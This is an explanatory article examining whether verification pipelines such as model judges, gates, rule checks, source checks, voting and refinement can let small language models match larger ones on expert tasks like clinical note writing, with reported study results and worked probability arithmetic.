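# Can checking replace scale? Verification pipelines and larger language models on expert tasks

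## The claim and the parts of a verification pipeline

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers usually state its size as the number of parameters, which are the numerical weights that training adjusts. The best-known way to reduce mistakes has been to build a model with more parameters. Another way is to use a verification pipeline, which adds checks that accept a model's answers, reject them, send them back for repair, or pass the case on to a stronger model or a person.

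Some researchers now claim that such a pipeline lets a smaller model match or beat a larger one that works without checks. The United Nations University says something similar in its guidance on AI agents, that a modest model can be more dependable than a strong one if the software around it is better. The claim matters most in fields such as medicine, law, science and security, where one wrong answer can do real damage. Another advantage of a small model in these fields is that a hospital or law firm can run it on its own machines.

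### One clinical note, step by step

*Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline from the health company Optum that turns the transcript of a doctor-patient conversation into a clinical note. The *generator*, the model that writes the answer, is Gemma-3-4B, a four-billion-parameter Google model that the researchers trained further on example notes. It runs on a single desktop-class computer.

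A *verifier* is whatever checks the answer. It can be a program, a proof checker (software that tests every step of a formal proof), a person or another model. A language model used as a verifier is called a *model judge*, and the Optum pipeline uses one for four checks. The judge tests whether the transcript supports each claim in the note, looks for clinical facts that the note leaves out, scores whether the note's sections fit together, and grades how serious each unsupported claim is.

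The *gate* is the rule for accepting or rejecting a draft based on these findings. Suppose the draft note lists a drug that nobody mentioned. The judge finds no support for it in the transcript and marks the claim as critical. The gate rejects any note with a critical unsupported claim, so the draft fails.

When an answer fails verification, a pipeline can draw new answers from the generator until one passes (*resampling*), send the draft back to the generator to revise using the verifier's findings (*refinement*), or hand the case to a larger model or a person (*escalation*). The Optum pipeline refines first, rewriting only the faulty sections, and after three failed rounds it escalates to GPT-4.1, an older and much larger OpenAI model.

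A model's *harness* is all the software around it, including its prompts, tools, memory, control loop and checks. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* notes that the same model can behave very differently when these change. Some parts of a harness, such as a calculator or a search tool, improve answers without checking anything, so a gain from a better harness does not necessarily come from checks.

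The judge in the Optum pipeline is Claude Sonnet 4.6, a large model from Anthropic, so a large model reads every draft in the "small" system. Anyone who claims that a small model suffices therefore has to specify what does the checking. *Blind Spots* (2026) offers a reason to use a large judge. Researchers took 32 attempts by a nine-billion-parameter model at each of a set of command-line tasks and asked various models to pick the attempt most likely to have succeeded. The small models picked worse than GLM-5.2, a larger model, even though small models can often produce a successful attempt themselves.

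### Accepted answers and all cases

Three rates describe how well a gate works. In an invented example, the generator gets 70 of 100 cases right and 30 wrong. The gate rejects 24 of the 30 wrong answers, so its *catch rate*, the share of wrong answers it rejects, is 80%, and its *miss rate*, the share it accepts, is 20%. (These are the true negative rate and the false positive rate in papers that count acceptance as the "positive" result.) The gate also rejects 7 of the 70 right answers, a *false alarm rate* of 10%.

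The pipeline delivers the remaining 69 answers. Its *coverage*, the share of all cases for which it delivers an answer, is 69%. Of these answers, 63 are right, so the *accepted accuracy* is 91%.

A larger model that answers all 100 cases and gets 85 right has lower accepted accuracy than the small model, 85% against 91%. But it delivers 85 right answers, while the small model delivers 63, fewer than it had before the check. Which comparison matters depends on what happens to the 31 rejected cases. If a doctor is available to write those notes by hand, each rejection takes some of the doctor's time; otherwise, it is a failure. Accepted accuracy can also mislead when reported without coverage, because a strict enough gate can make it high even for a poor generator, as long as the checks pick out right answers better than chance.

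The clinical notes show the same split. Across 250 conversations, the judge counted 13 critical unsupported claims in the small model's final notes, all in the 62 notes that the gate rejected. The judge found none in the 188 accepted notes, but the gate's rule guarantees that result, and those notes could still contain errors that the judge overlooked.

### Three comparisons under one claim

"Checking can replace scale" can refer to three comparisons. In the *checked-against-unchecked* comparison, a small model with checks is compared with a large model without them. In the *equal-checks* comparison, both models get the same checks. Either one becomes an *equal-resource* comparison if both sides may use only the same amount of money, computing or time.

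Fatehi and colleagues ran both generators through the same gate, so their results allow the first two comparisons side by side:

| Share of 250 cases with a note that passes the gate | First draft only | Up to three rounds, with refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B (small) | 26.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4.1 (large) | 74.8% | 98.4% |

After three rounds of checking and revision, the small model passes on 75.2% of notes, compared with 74.8% for GPT-4.1's first drafts. The difference is a single note, so this is a tie. With five rounds, the small model reaches 83.2%, a clear lead over those first drafts. But when GPT-4.1 also gets three rounds, it passes on 98.4%, and the small model is far behind again.

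Comparing a small model with checks to a large model without them changes both the model and the checks, and checks help any generator that still makes errors they can catch. A quarter of GPT-4.1's first drafts failed, and refinement repaired nearly all of them. For a small model to match a large one when both have checks, something else must also be true, perhaps that the large model has almost no room left to improve or that the harness does the part of the work at which the small model is weak.

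Bondarenko and Nikitin (2026), in *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both*, report a case of this kind. Models had to answer numerical questions from documents and name the passage that justified each answer. When the models wrote short programs and an interpreter ran them, one seven-billion-parameter model gained 28 percentage points, while a 72-billion model gained at most half a point. A 27-billion model with this harness scored 88.4%. The 72-billion model scored 87.3% when it answered directly, and 87.8% when it wrote programs and had the same amount of sampling as the 27-billion model.

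A small model seems to perform competitively here under nearly equal conditions, but the 27-billion-parameter model belongs to a newer generation (Qwen3.8, against Qwen2.5), so the difference in generation may explain the result as well as the harness does. The test had only 181 questions, so each score is uncertain by about 4.5 points either way. The program-writing step also lowered the score of another seven-billion-parameter model by 19 points, because that model stopped citing its passages carefully.

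Cost can also reverse a result. At list prices, one unchecked GPT-4.1 draft of a clinical note costs less than a cent. The Optum pipeline, including escalation, costs about 20 cents a note, nearly all of it for the judge, and GPT-4.1 with the same checks costs about 12 cents. At equal cost, these results give no reason to choose the small model, except that it keeps most of the note-writing on a local machine.

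Small models do better in other arrangements. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), GPT-4o checked a four-billion-parameter model's answers to 181 mathematics problems. The pair did as well as GPT-4o answering alone and used 193 GPT-4o tokens per problem instead of 483 (tokens are the word fragments that vendors bill for). That count excludes the small model's tokens, which are cheap only for someone who already has the hardware to run it.

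### What "larger" means

Most of the largest developers do not publish the size of their models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes its size.

Outside estimates of a closed model's size are unreliable. Bojie Li, the chief scientist of a start-up, inferred from models' knowledge of obscure facts that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, two other researchers removed ambiguous questions and corrected the scoring, and the estimate fell to about 1.5 trillion. They do not trust that number either, and Li agreed that his method cannot yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

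Published parameter counts also need careful reading, because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for each token. Their active parameter count is therefore much lower than their total count. The active count is a guide to the computation each token takes, but *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) warns that it can hide the memory burden, since the computer still has to hold all the weights. The total count is a better guide to knowledge of rare facts. In Li's data, it explained 79% of the variation between mixture-of-experts models, while the active count explained 51%.

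Price is a possible substitute, since every buyer can see it, but it also reflects the vendor's profit margin and how efficiently it runs the model. Capability is another. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes an index that combines results into one score per model. The best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones on that index by about four months on average since January 2026.

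If "larger" just means "more capable", though, the claim is that checks can make up for a weaker model, whatever its size. This is often the only version that anyone can test with closed models. It also allows for the possibility that a small new model is stronger than a big old one even without checks. If a study reports how each model does on the task without checks, readers can tell which model was weaker to begin with.

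### Where the claim comes from

The best-known early result comes from OpenAI's *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The team collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems that each take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. They trained a generator on the worked solutions, had it write 100 solutions to every training problem, and labeled each solution right or wrong by its final number alone. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. On a new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier ranked highest. The verifier ranks solutions but has no gate, so the system always answers and its coverage is 100%.

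OpenAI said the method was appealing because verification is often simpler than generation. With a generator and a verifier of six billion parameters each, the system slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that had been trained on the same problems and gave one answer per problem. Cobbe and colleagues equated the gain with a 30-fold increase in model size.

This comparison set a smaller model with a verifier against a larger model without one. When both models had verifiers in the same study, the larger one did better. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 175-billion-parameter model scored 35% alone and 55% with a verifier of its own size. The first comparison also gave the smaller model more computation. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so writing and then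 reading 100 solutions with six-billion-parameter models takes about seven times as much computation as writing one solution with a 175-billion-parameter model.

The experiment also exposed a weakness of learned verifiers. Performance rose as the small generator wrote more solutions per problem, up to about 400, then started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that generating more solutions also produces more wrong ones that the verifier mistakenly scores highly.

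Later work used smaller models. In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) paired a generator and a verifier of 1.3 billion parameters each and solved 81.5% of the GSM8K test problems. GPT-3.5, which had written their training problems, solved 77.4%. Better training data raised the generator's score from 44.6% to 68.2%, and the verifier added another 13 points, so checking contributed less to the improvement than the data did.

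*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 72% after training on such problems, well above the 55% that OpenAI's largest system reached in 2021. The 2021 result still shows how checks and size can trade off, but not how small and large models compare today.

The other common reference is *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a position paper from NVIDIA researchers (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025). They define a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers fast enough for one user, which in 2025 meant most models under ten billion parameters. They argue that such models are good enough for most of the work inside AI agents (systems in which a model carries out a task by calling tools and other software), because that work is largely narrow and repetitive. Small models are also easier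 to adapt, and by their estimate a seven-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. For tasks that need broad ability, they recommend a mixed system that uses small models by default and calls a large one sparingly.

Belcak and colleagues address the objection that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation. They answer that developers can train a small model for its one task and let it reason for longer, and that an agent breaks hard problems into easy pieces anyway. They concede that large shared data centres may cancel the small model's cost advantage.

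The paper offers little direct support for the claim about checking, since it mentions feedback from verifiers only in passing, as one of several ways to strengthen a small model. Its evidence is also at least a generation old. It cites small models that beat large ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but newer models of both sizes have since been released.

### Expert tasks with costly errors

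Grade-school arithmetic is convenient for studying verification because every problem has one correct numerical answer, a program can mark thousands of answers in seconds, and wrong answers harm nobody.

Expert work differs in each of these respects. An invented laboratory value in a clinical note can lead to the wrong treatment, so a low average error rate is not enough if the few remaining errors are dangerous. The people who can recognise such an error are scarce and expensive, and many studies do without them. No clinician graded the notes in the Optum experiment, for example. There is often no exact answer key either, because two doctors can write different notes about the same visit and both be right. When Fatehi and colleagues put the reference notes from their own data set through the gate, only 32.4% passed, mostly because the gate requires a fuller list of facts than those notes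 contain. A pass rate on such a task measures agreement with the gate's rules, and only an outside judgement, such as a clinician's, can establish whether those rules match good medical practice.

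## How the checks find errors

A gate's reliability depends on its checks, and some checks are more conclusive than others. A proof checker can settle a question, whereas agreement among several models only makes an answer more likely to be right.

A hypothetical clinical note shows the differences. Clinical notes usually have four sections: what the patient reports (Subjective), what the doctor observed or measured (Objective), the diagnosis (Assessment) and the next steps (Plan). Suppose a small model drafts a note from a visit transcript and makes three mistakes. It lists a potassium level of 5.9, high enough to worry a doctor, although nobody mentioned potassium. It puts the instruction to return in two weeks under Assessment instead of Plan. It also leaves out warfarin, a blood thinner the patient said she takes.

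Commercial products make similar mistakes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three products that write clinical notes. A panel of AI models upheld at least one error in 31% of the 565 notes. Missing or wrong allergy and medication details were the largest group of errors. Two of the products also described physical examinations in their notes on telephone consultations.

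### Proof checkers and execution

A proof checker such as Lean takes a statement and its proof, both written in a formal language, and rejects the proof if any step does not follow from the earlier ones. An accepted proof shows that the formal statement is true, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what they intended. Most expert questions, including the clinical note, have no formal statement.

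Execution means running the answer and looking at what happens. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a bug report about timestamps that lose their time zone. A model edits two files. The pipeline first checks whether each edit applies cleanly and passes its own tests, then runs the rest of the project's tests, which may show that the repair broke something else. Even if all the tests pass, an edit may satisfy the test that came with it without fixing the reported problem.

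A program could recompute the body mass index in the clinical note from the patient's height and weight, but no program can determine whether anyone measured her potassium.

### Fixed rules

Fixed rules check an answer's format, test whether numbers fall in a plausible range, look facts up in a database, or search for contradictions. A person writes each rule once, and it gives the same result on the same input every time, but it finds only the errors its writer thought of.

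A range rule would flag a potassium level of 59 but not 5.9, which is a possible value. A search of the laboratory's records would expose the invented test, because they don't contain it. A comparison with the patient's medication list would reveal the missing warfarin if the list is up to date. A rule could find the misplaced instruction by searching for phrases like "return in" outside the Plan section, but it would miss other wordings.

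A pipeline can also use rules to withhold answers. Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, added three rules to a small model that sorts orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories. The system accepts a result only if the model's confidence is at least 60%, the note mentions symptoms that a physician-reviewed list links to the category, and the text is in the expected script. Otherwise it refers the note to a person. On a test of 5,000 notes, the system accepted results for 72.3% and got 84.4% of those right, compared with 71.5% when it accepted everything. These figures imply that the rules held back about 60% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones.

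Afoud and Wu tested fixed rules in a pilot of VReAct, a design that surrounds an AI agent with separate checks. The agent, an eight-billion-parameter model, had to answer questions that each required four linked look-ups in a set of 20 paragraphs. The pilot had only five questions and 47 runs. Without checks, the agent answered none of the questions and kept searching until it hit a step limit or the provider cut it off. With fixed rules and no model judge, it got four of the five right and declined to answer the other.

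Across all versions of the system, nine rejections led the agent to a different answer that then passed. Fixed rules made eight of these rejections and a model judge made one. The rules require no model calls, though each new attempt does. The judge caught the agent submitting a placeholder instead of an answer, and the researchers later wrote a three-line rule for that error.

The pilot cannot show that the rules caused the improvement, because the versions with rules also had loop controls. One of these controls stopped the agent from repeating an identical search. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this control alone may explain why the agent stopped looping.

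One question also led to an error that no check on a single step could find. The agent's second step returned the wrong navigator. The third step was supposed to look up who had explored "the region" found in the second, but that step had found a person, and the search returned James Cook. Each result passed its checks because it had the right type and appeared in a retrieved paragraph. Catching this error requires a check on how the steps fit together, such as a rule that rejects a person where the next step needs a region.

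### Comparison with a source

When an answer should be based on a document, a verifier can check it against that document. The verifier splits the answer into single claims, finds the relevant passage for each and tests whether the passage supports the claim. A language model usually does the splitting and testing. In the example, nothing in the source transcript supports a potassium level of 5.9, so the check finds the invented value.

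The splitting matters because one sentence can combine an invention with a fact, as in "Potassium was 5.9 and she should return in two weeks." An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that verifiers sometimes passed such unsplit claims when the evidence supported only one part. Models can split text accurately. Two researchers read 410 split claims for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) and found that one misstated the original and 13 made no sense without their context.

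An unsupported claim is not always an error. For example, doctors routinely record the absence of a symptom even if nobody discussed it at length. Fatehi and colleagues therefore have their judge sort unsupported claims into four categories. Two of these cover ordinary conventions of note-writing and do not count against the note.

In other cases, the words are in the source but do not justify the conclusion. *VERGE* (2026) describes a system that searches clinical notes for symptoms of early-onset colorectal cancer, which occurs in younger adults. The system checks separately whether the note contains the evidence and whether the claim interprets it correctly. For instance, it would reject a stepfather's colon cancer as family history because it requires a biological relative.

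Comparing the text with its source does not catch the misplaced instruction, because the doctor did tell the patient to return in two weeks. Catching it requires checking whether each section contains the right kind of material, which is one reason the Optum pipeline scores structure separately.

The missing warfarin is harder to find, because a verifier that starts from the note's claims has no claim about warfarin to test. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave model judges pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. When the error was an added or altered fact, eight judge designs scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When it was a missing fact, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. A judge that the team runs in production was also close to chance on missing facts.

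Rewording the instructions and asking the judge eight times instead of once made little difference to how well it found omissions. Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note helped more. This replaces the question "Is anything missing?" with specific ones such as "Does the note mention warfarin?", which a model can answer by searching the text. Even so, the better of two such methods flagged only 37% of the notes with an omission.

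### An answer can have support and still be false

A source check tests whether the source supports the answer, not whether the source is right. If a web page wrongly lists Sydney as the capital of Australia, the answer "Sydney" will pass. In the clinical example, if the patient misremembers her dose of warfarin, a note that repeats her mistake will pass because it matches the transcript.

The Sydney example comes from *Verify, Then Vote* (2026), in which Grainulation, a small company, studied its own method. Five models with roughly two to seven billion parameters ran on one laptop-class computer. For each question, each model wrote a search query, received five passages from Wikipedia or research abstracts, gave an answer and cited up to three passages. The checker was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much more capable model that ran on Anthropic's servers. It was given one sentence stating the answer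 and one cited passage, and judged whether the passage supported the answer, contradicted it or had too little information to tell.

A fixed rule then chose the answer. It started with the answer most models gave and switched only to one the checker had found support for. On 1,000 questions, accuracy rose from 77.1% with a simple vote to 85.0% with the rule. Every change that affected accuracy occurred on the 526 questions where some models were right and others wrong. On those questions, the rule corrected 91 wrong answers and replaced 12 right answers with wrong ones. Part of the gain may come from ties, which the vote broke at random and the rule broke in a fixed order.

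Before the experiment, the company set a safety limit of 5% on the share of the vote's correct answers that the rule could turn into wrong ones. The rule did this to 12 of 376, or 3.2%. With so few cases, though, the true rate could have been as high as 5.5%, so the rule failed the test.

Grainulation then changed the rule to keep the starting answer whenever a source already supported it. With five different models, the new rule corrected 73 answers and spoiled three of 400, which passed the test. But the second test reused the same questions, and the company had designed the change after seeing the first results. The second test therefore shows that the rule works with other models, but it doesn't show whether the rule works on new questions.

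The company also tested whether the checker used the passages by removing the cited text or replacing it with unrelated text. This eliminated 76 of the 91 corrections. Most of the gain therefore depended on the passages, though Sonnet may also have used information from its training.

Grainulation also used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to prove that the rule can replace a right answer with a wrong one only if the checker found support for the wrong one. The proof covers only the rule's logic, not whether the source is true or whether the checker read it correctly.

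The final comparison gives the most telling evidence on whether small models can replace a large one. Given the same answers and passages, Sonnet chose the best answer directly and was right on 93.9% of the 526 questions, compared with 86.5% for the rule. It also cost less, about 1.4 cents a question instead of 2.1. The separate checks have the advantage of leaving a saved record, which lets the company see why the rule chose an answer and try new rules without paying for more model calls.

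### Model judges with a rubric

Many qualities of expert work cannot be checked against a source or a rule. For these, developers often give a model judge a rubric, a list of criteria such as "states the correct dose" or "advises the patient when to seek help". The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program combines the verdicts into a score that the gate compares with a threshold.

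Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested whether judges using a rubric catch errors in answers to medical questions. They inserted one clinical error into each of a model's answers and had a judge score the original and altered versions with the same rubric. The scores often did not change. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no visible difference to the score. Judges did best when a criterion named the fact to check, and worst on errors the rubric's writer had not foreseen.

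The same study suggests that a smaller judge can be enough when the rubric contains the specific facts needed to assess an answer. Results depended heavily on the judge's capability when the rubric was general, but the gap between weaker and stronger judges narrowed when it included specific facts, because the judge no longer had to know the medicine. When the researchers removed the criteria about specific facts, the share of hard cases in which the right and wrong answers tied rose from 3.6% to 39%. However, someone has to supply those facts, and for a new patient that can be most of the work.

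A rubric for the example note could include a criterion that each section contains only what belongs there, which would catch the misplaced instruction. The criterion "Lists all current medications" could catch the missing warfarin, but only if the judge also has the transcript and goes through it drug by drug. No criterion is likely to mention potassium, since nobody expected the note to contain it.

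The gate can pass a note even when the judge has correctly found an error in it. The Optum gate requires a completeness score of at least 90%. Suppose a visit produces 20 key facts and the note leaves out only warfarin. By a simple count, the note is 95% complete and passes, although the judge noticed the omission. The gate rejects any note with a critical unsupported claim but has no such rule for a critical omission.

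How strict a model judge is also depends on its instructions. In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues had the same model review 1,295 suspected errors twice, with the same evidence and settings. It upheld 9.3% of them when told to dismiss any suspicion it could reasonably dispute, and 79.0% under a lenient instruction. An error rate from a model judge therefore means little unless the reader knows what instructions the judge was given.

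### Agreement among samples or models

A pipeline can also check an answer without a source or a rubric. It collects several answers to the same question, from one model or from several, and accepts the most common answer if enough of them agree. This works well against random slips, because there are many ways to make an arithmetic mistake and two models seldom make the same one, but it does not catch errors that the models share.

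Such errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both missed a question, they picked the same wrong option considerably more often than the third of the time expected by chance. Two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed. Agreement on errors was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so using better models does not remove the problem.

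In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

The effect depends on the subject. The four models in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) were unanimously wrong on none of the 530 mathematics problems but on six of the 198 graduate-level science questions. On one of those six, all four gave an amount of energy per mole, as chemists usually do, but the answer key gave it per gram.

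To apply this check to the clinical note, a pipeline would generate several drafts and compare their claims. An invented potassium level in one draft would probably be absent from the others, so the error would stand out. But if the model tends to put follow-up instructions under Assessment, or to overlook drugs that patients mention in passing, every draft will contain the same mistake and the check will miss it.

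### Combining weak verifiers

Several imperfect verifiers can be more useful together than any one of them, but only if the pipeline's designers know which to trust. They usually find out by testing each verifier on answers that experts have marked, which is expensive. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, a method that estimates each verifier's reliability mostly from the verifiers' own votes.

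The idea is that verifiers which are often right must often agree with one another. Let *r* be the share of answers that are right. Let *a* be the probability that a verifier accepts a right answer, and *m* its miss rate, the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If verifiers 1 and 2 make their mistakes independently, then

P(1 accepts) = *r* × *a*₁ + (1 − *r*) × *m*₁

P(1 and 2 both accept) = *r* × *a*₁ × *a*₂ + (1 − *r*) × *m*₁ × *m*₂

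Counting the left-hand sides doesn't require knowing which answers are right, and a small set of marked answers gives an estimate of *r*. Three verifiers give three equations of each kind, enough to solve for the six unknown values of *a* and *m*. With more verifiers, there are more equations than unknowns, and Weaver searches for the values that fit best.

These values determine how much each vote counts. For example, if a hypothetical verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If it accepts 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, the factor is only 1.2. Weaver multiplies the factors for all the verifiers and returns the answer with the highest resulting probability.

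The equations also have a mirror-image solution in which good verifiers appear bad, and ruling it out requires that most verifiers do better than chance. Weaver drops verifiers that accept nearly all answers or nearly none when their acceptance rate does not fit the share of answers that are right. The assumption that verifiers make mistakes independently is harder to satisfy. If several verifiers tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement makes them look reliable and their votes get too much weight.

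Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver on four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. A generator wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 open models scored them. The averages were:

| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, majority vote | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Weaver with small verifiers | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, one answer | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, majority vote | 71.6% |
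| Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver | 87.6% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini, one answer | 86.7% |

With Weaver, the eight-billion-parameter model slightly beat a single answer from the 70-billion model and came close to its majority vote. When both models used Weaver, the smaller one was nearly 18 points behind. The 70-billion model with Weaver matched o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, but it wrote 100 answers per question, while o3-mini wrote one. All of these models are at least a year and a half old.

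It is less clear how few labeled answers are enough. In one comparison, the average was 84.5% with 1% of the data labeled and 87.5% with 5%. The verifiers also take a lot of computing to run, so the team trained a single 400-million-parameter model to imitate their combined score. It kept about 98% of the accuracy and needed less than 1% of the computing for verification. However, the team trained and tested it on different parts of the same question sets, so it may do worse on unfamiliar work.

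### After a rejection

Once a check finds an error, the simplest response is to withhold the answer, as Ali and colleagues do with uncertain orthopaedic notes. This prevents harm from the errors the checks catch, but a person has to do the work instead.

Resampling helps most with random errors. A new draft of the example note would probably not contain the invented potassium level, but it would be less likely to mention the warfarin if the model tends to overlook such remarks. Each new draft also gives the model another chance to make an error that the checks miss.

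In refinement, the generator is told what was wrong with its draft, but many small models cannot use this information. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with strict requirements, such as an exact word count or certain words in certain places. After each draft, a program correctly listed every remaining fault, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success ranged from 17.4% for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 99.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In failed runs, the model often returned to a draft that the program had already rejected.

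Factors other than size also mattered. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reached 75.8%, slightly more than the 70-billion version and far more than the 38.1% of a Qwen model with eight billion parameters. When small models started from the same faulty drafts, the small Llama still did far better than the others. Anyone who builds a pipeline around refinement should therefore test how well the generator revises, as well as how good its first drafts are.

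A revision can also damage parts of the answer that were fine. When the Optum team asked its small model to add a missing fact to one section, the model sometimes copied material from the Plan into the Assessment, the same kind of error as the misplaced instruction in the example. Telling the model to leave the good sections alone did not reliably work, so the software now keeps them unchanged.

Escalation doesn't rely on the small model to repair its own work, but it requires a call to a larger model or some of an expert's time. Like the other responses, it begins only after a check has rejected the answer, so if no check catches the missing warfarin, the larger model never receives the note.

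### When a model reviews its own work

The simplest verifier is the generator itself, instructed to look for mistakes. But a second reading adds no new information, so if the model accepted a false claim when it wrote the answer, it will probably accept it again during the review. In the example, a model that rereads only its note cannot detect the invented potassium level. If it also rereads the transcript, it is doing a source check.

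In Afoud and Wu's pilot, the same small model acted as agent and judge. As judge, it rejected every plan, repeatedly on the grounds that the plan did not guarantee what a later search would find, which no plan can do.

Evidence suggests that models are also less likely to correct errors in their own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented models with identical errors, either in their own answer or in someone else's. On average, they failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in another's. The weakness is partly habit, since adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced that failure rate by 89.3%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). A pipeline might therefore work better if it presented the model's draft as someone else's text.

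Self-review can work when the model can test its answer against explicit conditions. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. After review, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and none of its right answers became wrong. On a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly.

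Stav and colleagues found that self-review helped on average across all their tasks and models. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also reports gains from self-review, but more stable results from correction with outside information. An average gain is of little use in medicine or law if the review turns a right answer into a wrong one and nothing outside the model catches the change.

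## What probability allows: when a check can make up for a weaker model

In the earlier example, the small model gets 70 of 100 cases right, and the gate rejects 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The same arithmetic applies to any model and any gate, and we can use it to work out how good a check must be for a small model to match a large one.

Let *p* be the generator's accuracy, *a* the false alarm rate and *m* the miss rate. (In Weaver's equations, *a* was the rate at which a verifier accepts right answers. Here it is the rate at which the gate rejects them.) A share *p* of the answers is right, and the gate accepts 1 − *a* of those. The other 1 − *p* are wrong, and the gate accepts *m* of those. Therefore

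coverage = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*m*

accepted accuracy = *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*m*]

In the example, coverage is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and accepted accuracy is 0.63 / 0.69, or 91.3%. Suppose a large model without checks answers all 100 cases and gets 90 right. The small model's accepted answers are slightly more accurate, but it leaves 31 cases unanswered.

*Odds Law* (2026) expresses the same rule in odds, the number of right answers for every wrong one. The small model starts with odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. Acceptance by the gate multiplies these odds by (1 − *a*)/*m* = 4.5, raising them to 10.5. A verifier's vote in Weaver also multiplies the odds. The large model's odds are 90 to 10, or 9. To match that, the gate must multiply the small model's odds by at least 3.86. With a false alarm rate of 10%, it can therefore miss no more than 23% of the errors.

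The table gives this limit for other pairs of models, always with a false alarm rate of 10%.

| Small model's accuracy | Highest miss rate that matches a 90% model | ... a 95% model | ... a 99% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| 70% | 23.3% | 11.1% | 2.1% |
| 80% | 40.0% | 18.9% | 3.6% |

A mediocre check is enough for a small model to match a large one when the two are close in accuracy and the large one still makes many mistakes. Even a small model that is right 80% of the time needs a check that catches more than 96% of its errors to match a large model that is right 99% of the time.

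The miss rate affects accepted accuracy much more than the false alarm rate does. If the false alarm rate in the example doubles to 20%, accepted accuracy falls only to 90.3%, although coverage drops to 62%. If the miss rate doubles to 40% instead, accepted accuracy falls to 84%.

Whether 69 answers at 91.3% accuracy are better than 100 answers at 90% depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each right answer counts as 1, each unanswered case as 0 and each wrong answer as −*c*, the small model with its gate scores 63 − 6*c* and the large model scores 90 − 10*c*. The small model scores higher when *c* is above 6.75, but above 10.5 its score is negative and using neither model is better. So if nobody takes over the rejected cases, the checked small model is the best choice only when a wrong answer does roughly 7 to 10 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

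### Resampling when some cases are harder than others

A pipeline can try to answer the remaining 31 cases by resampling. If every case were equally hard, each new draw would have the same odds as the first. The pipeline would then beat the large model outright, answering all 100 cases with 91.3% accuracy and using an average of 1/0.69, or about 1.45, draws per case.

But cases differ in difficulty. Suppose the small model's accuracy is 95% on half of the cases and 45% on the other half, which still averages 70%. Resampling until an answer passes the check then gives 98.8% accuracy on the easy cases and 78.6% on the hard ones. Overall accuracy is 88.7%, below the large model's 90%.

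This is because the gate accepts most of the easy cases on the first draw, so about 24 of the 31 cases left are hard.

| Draw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of these answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63.0 | 6.0 | 91.3% |
| Second | 15.6 | 2.7 | 85.1% |
| Third | 5.5 | 1.3 | 81.0% |
| All later draws | 4.6 | 1.2 | 79.1% |

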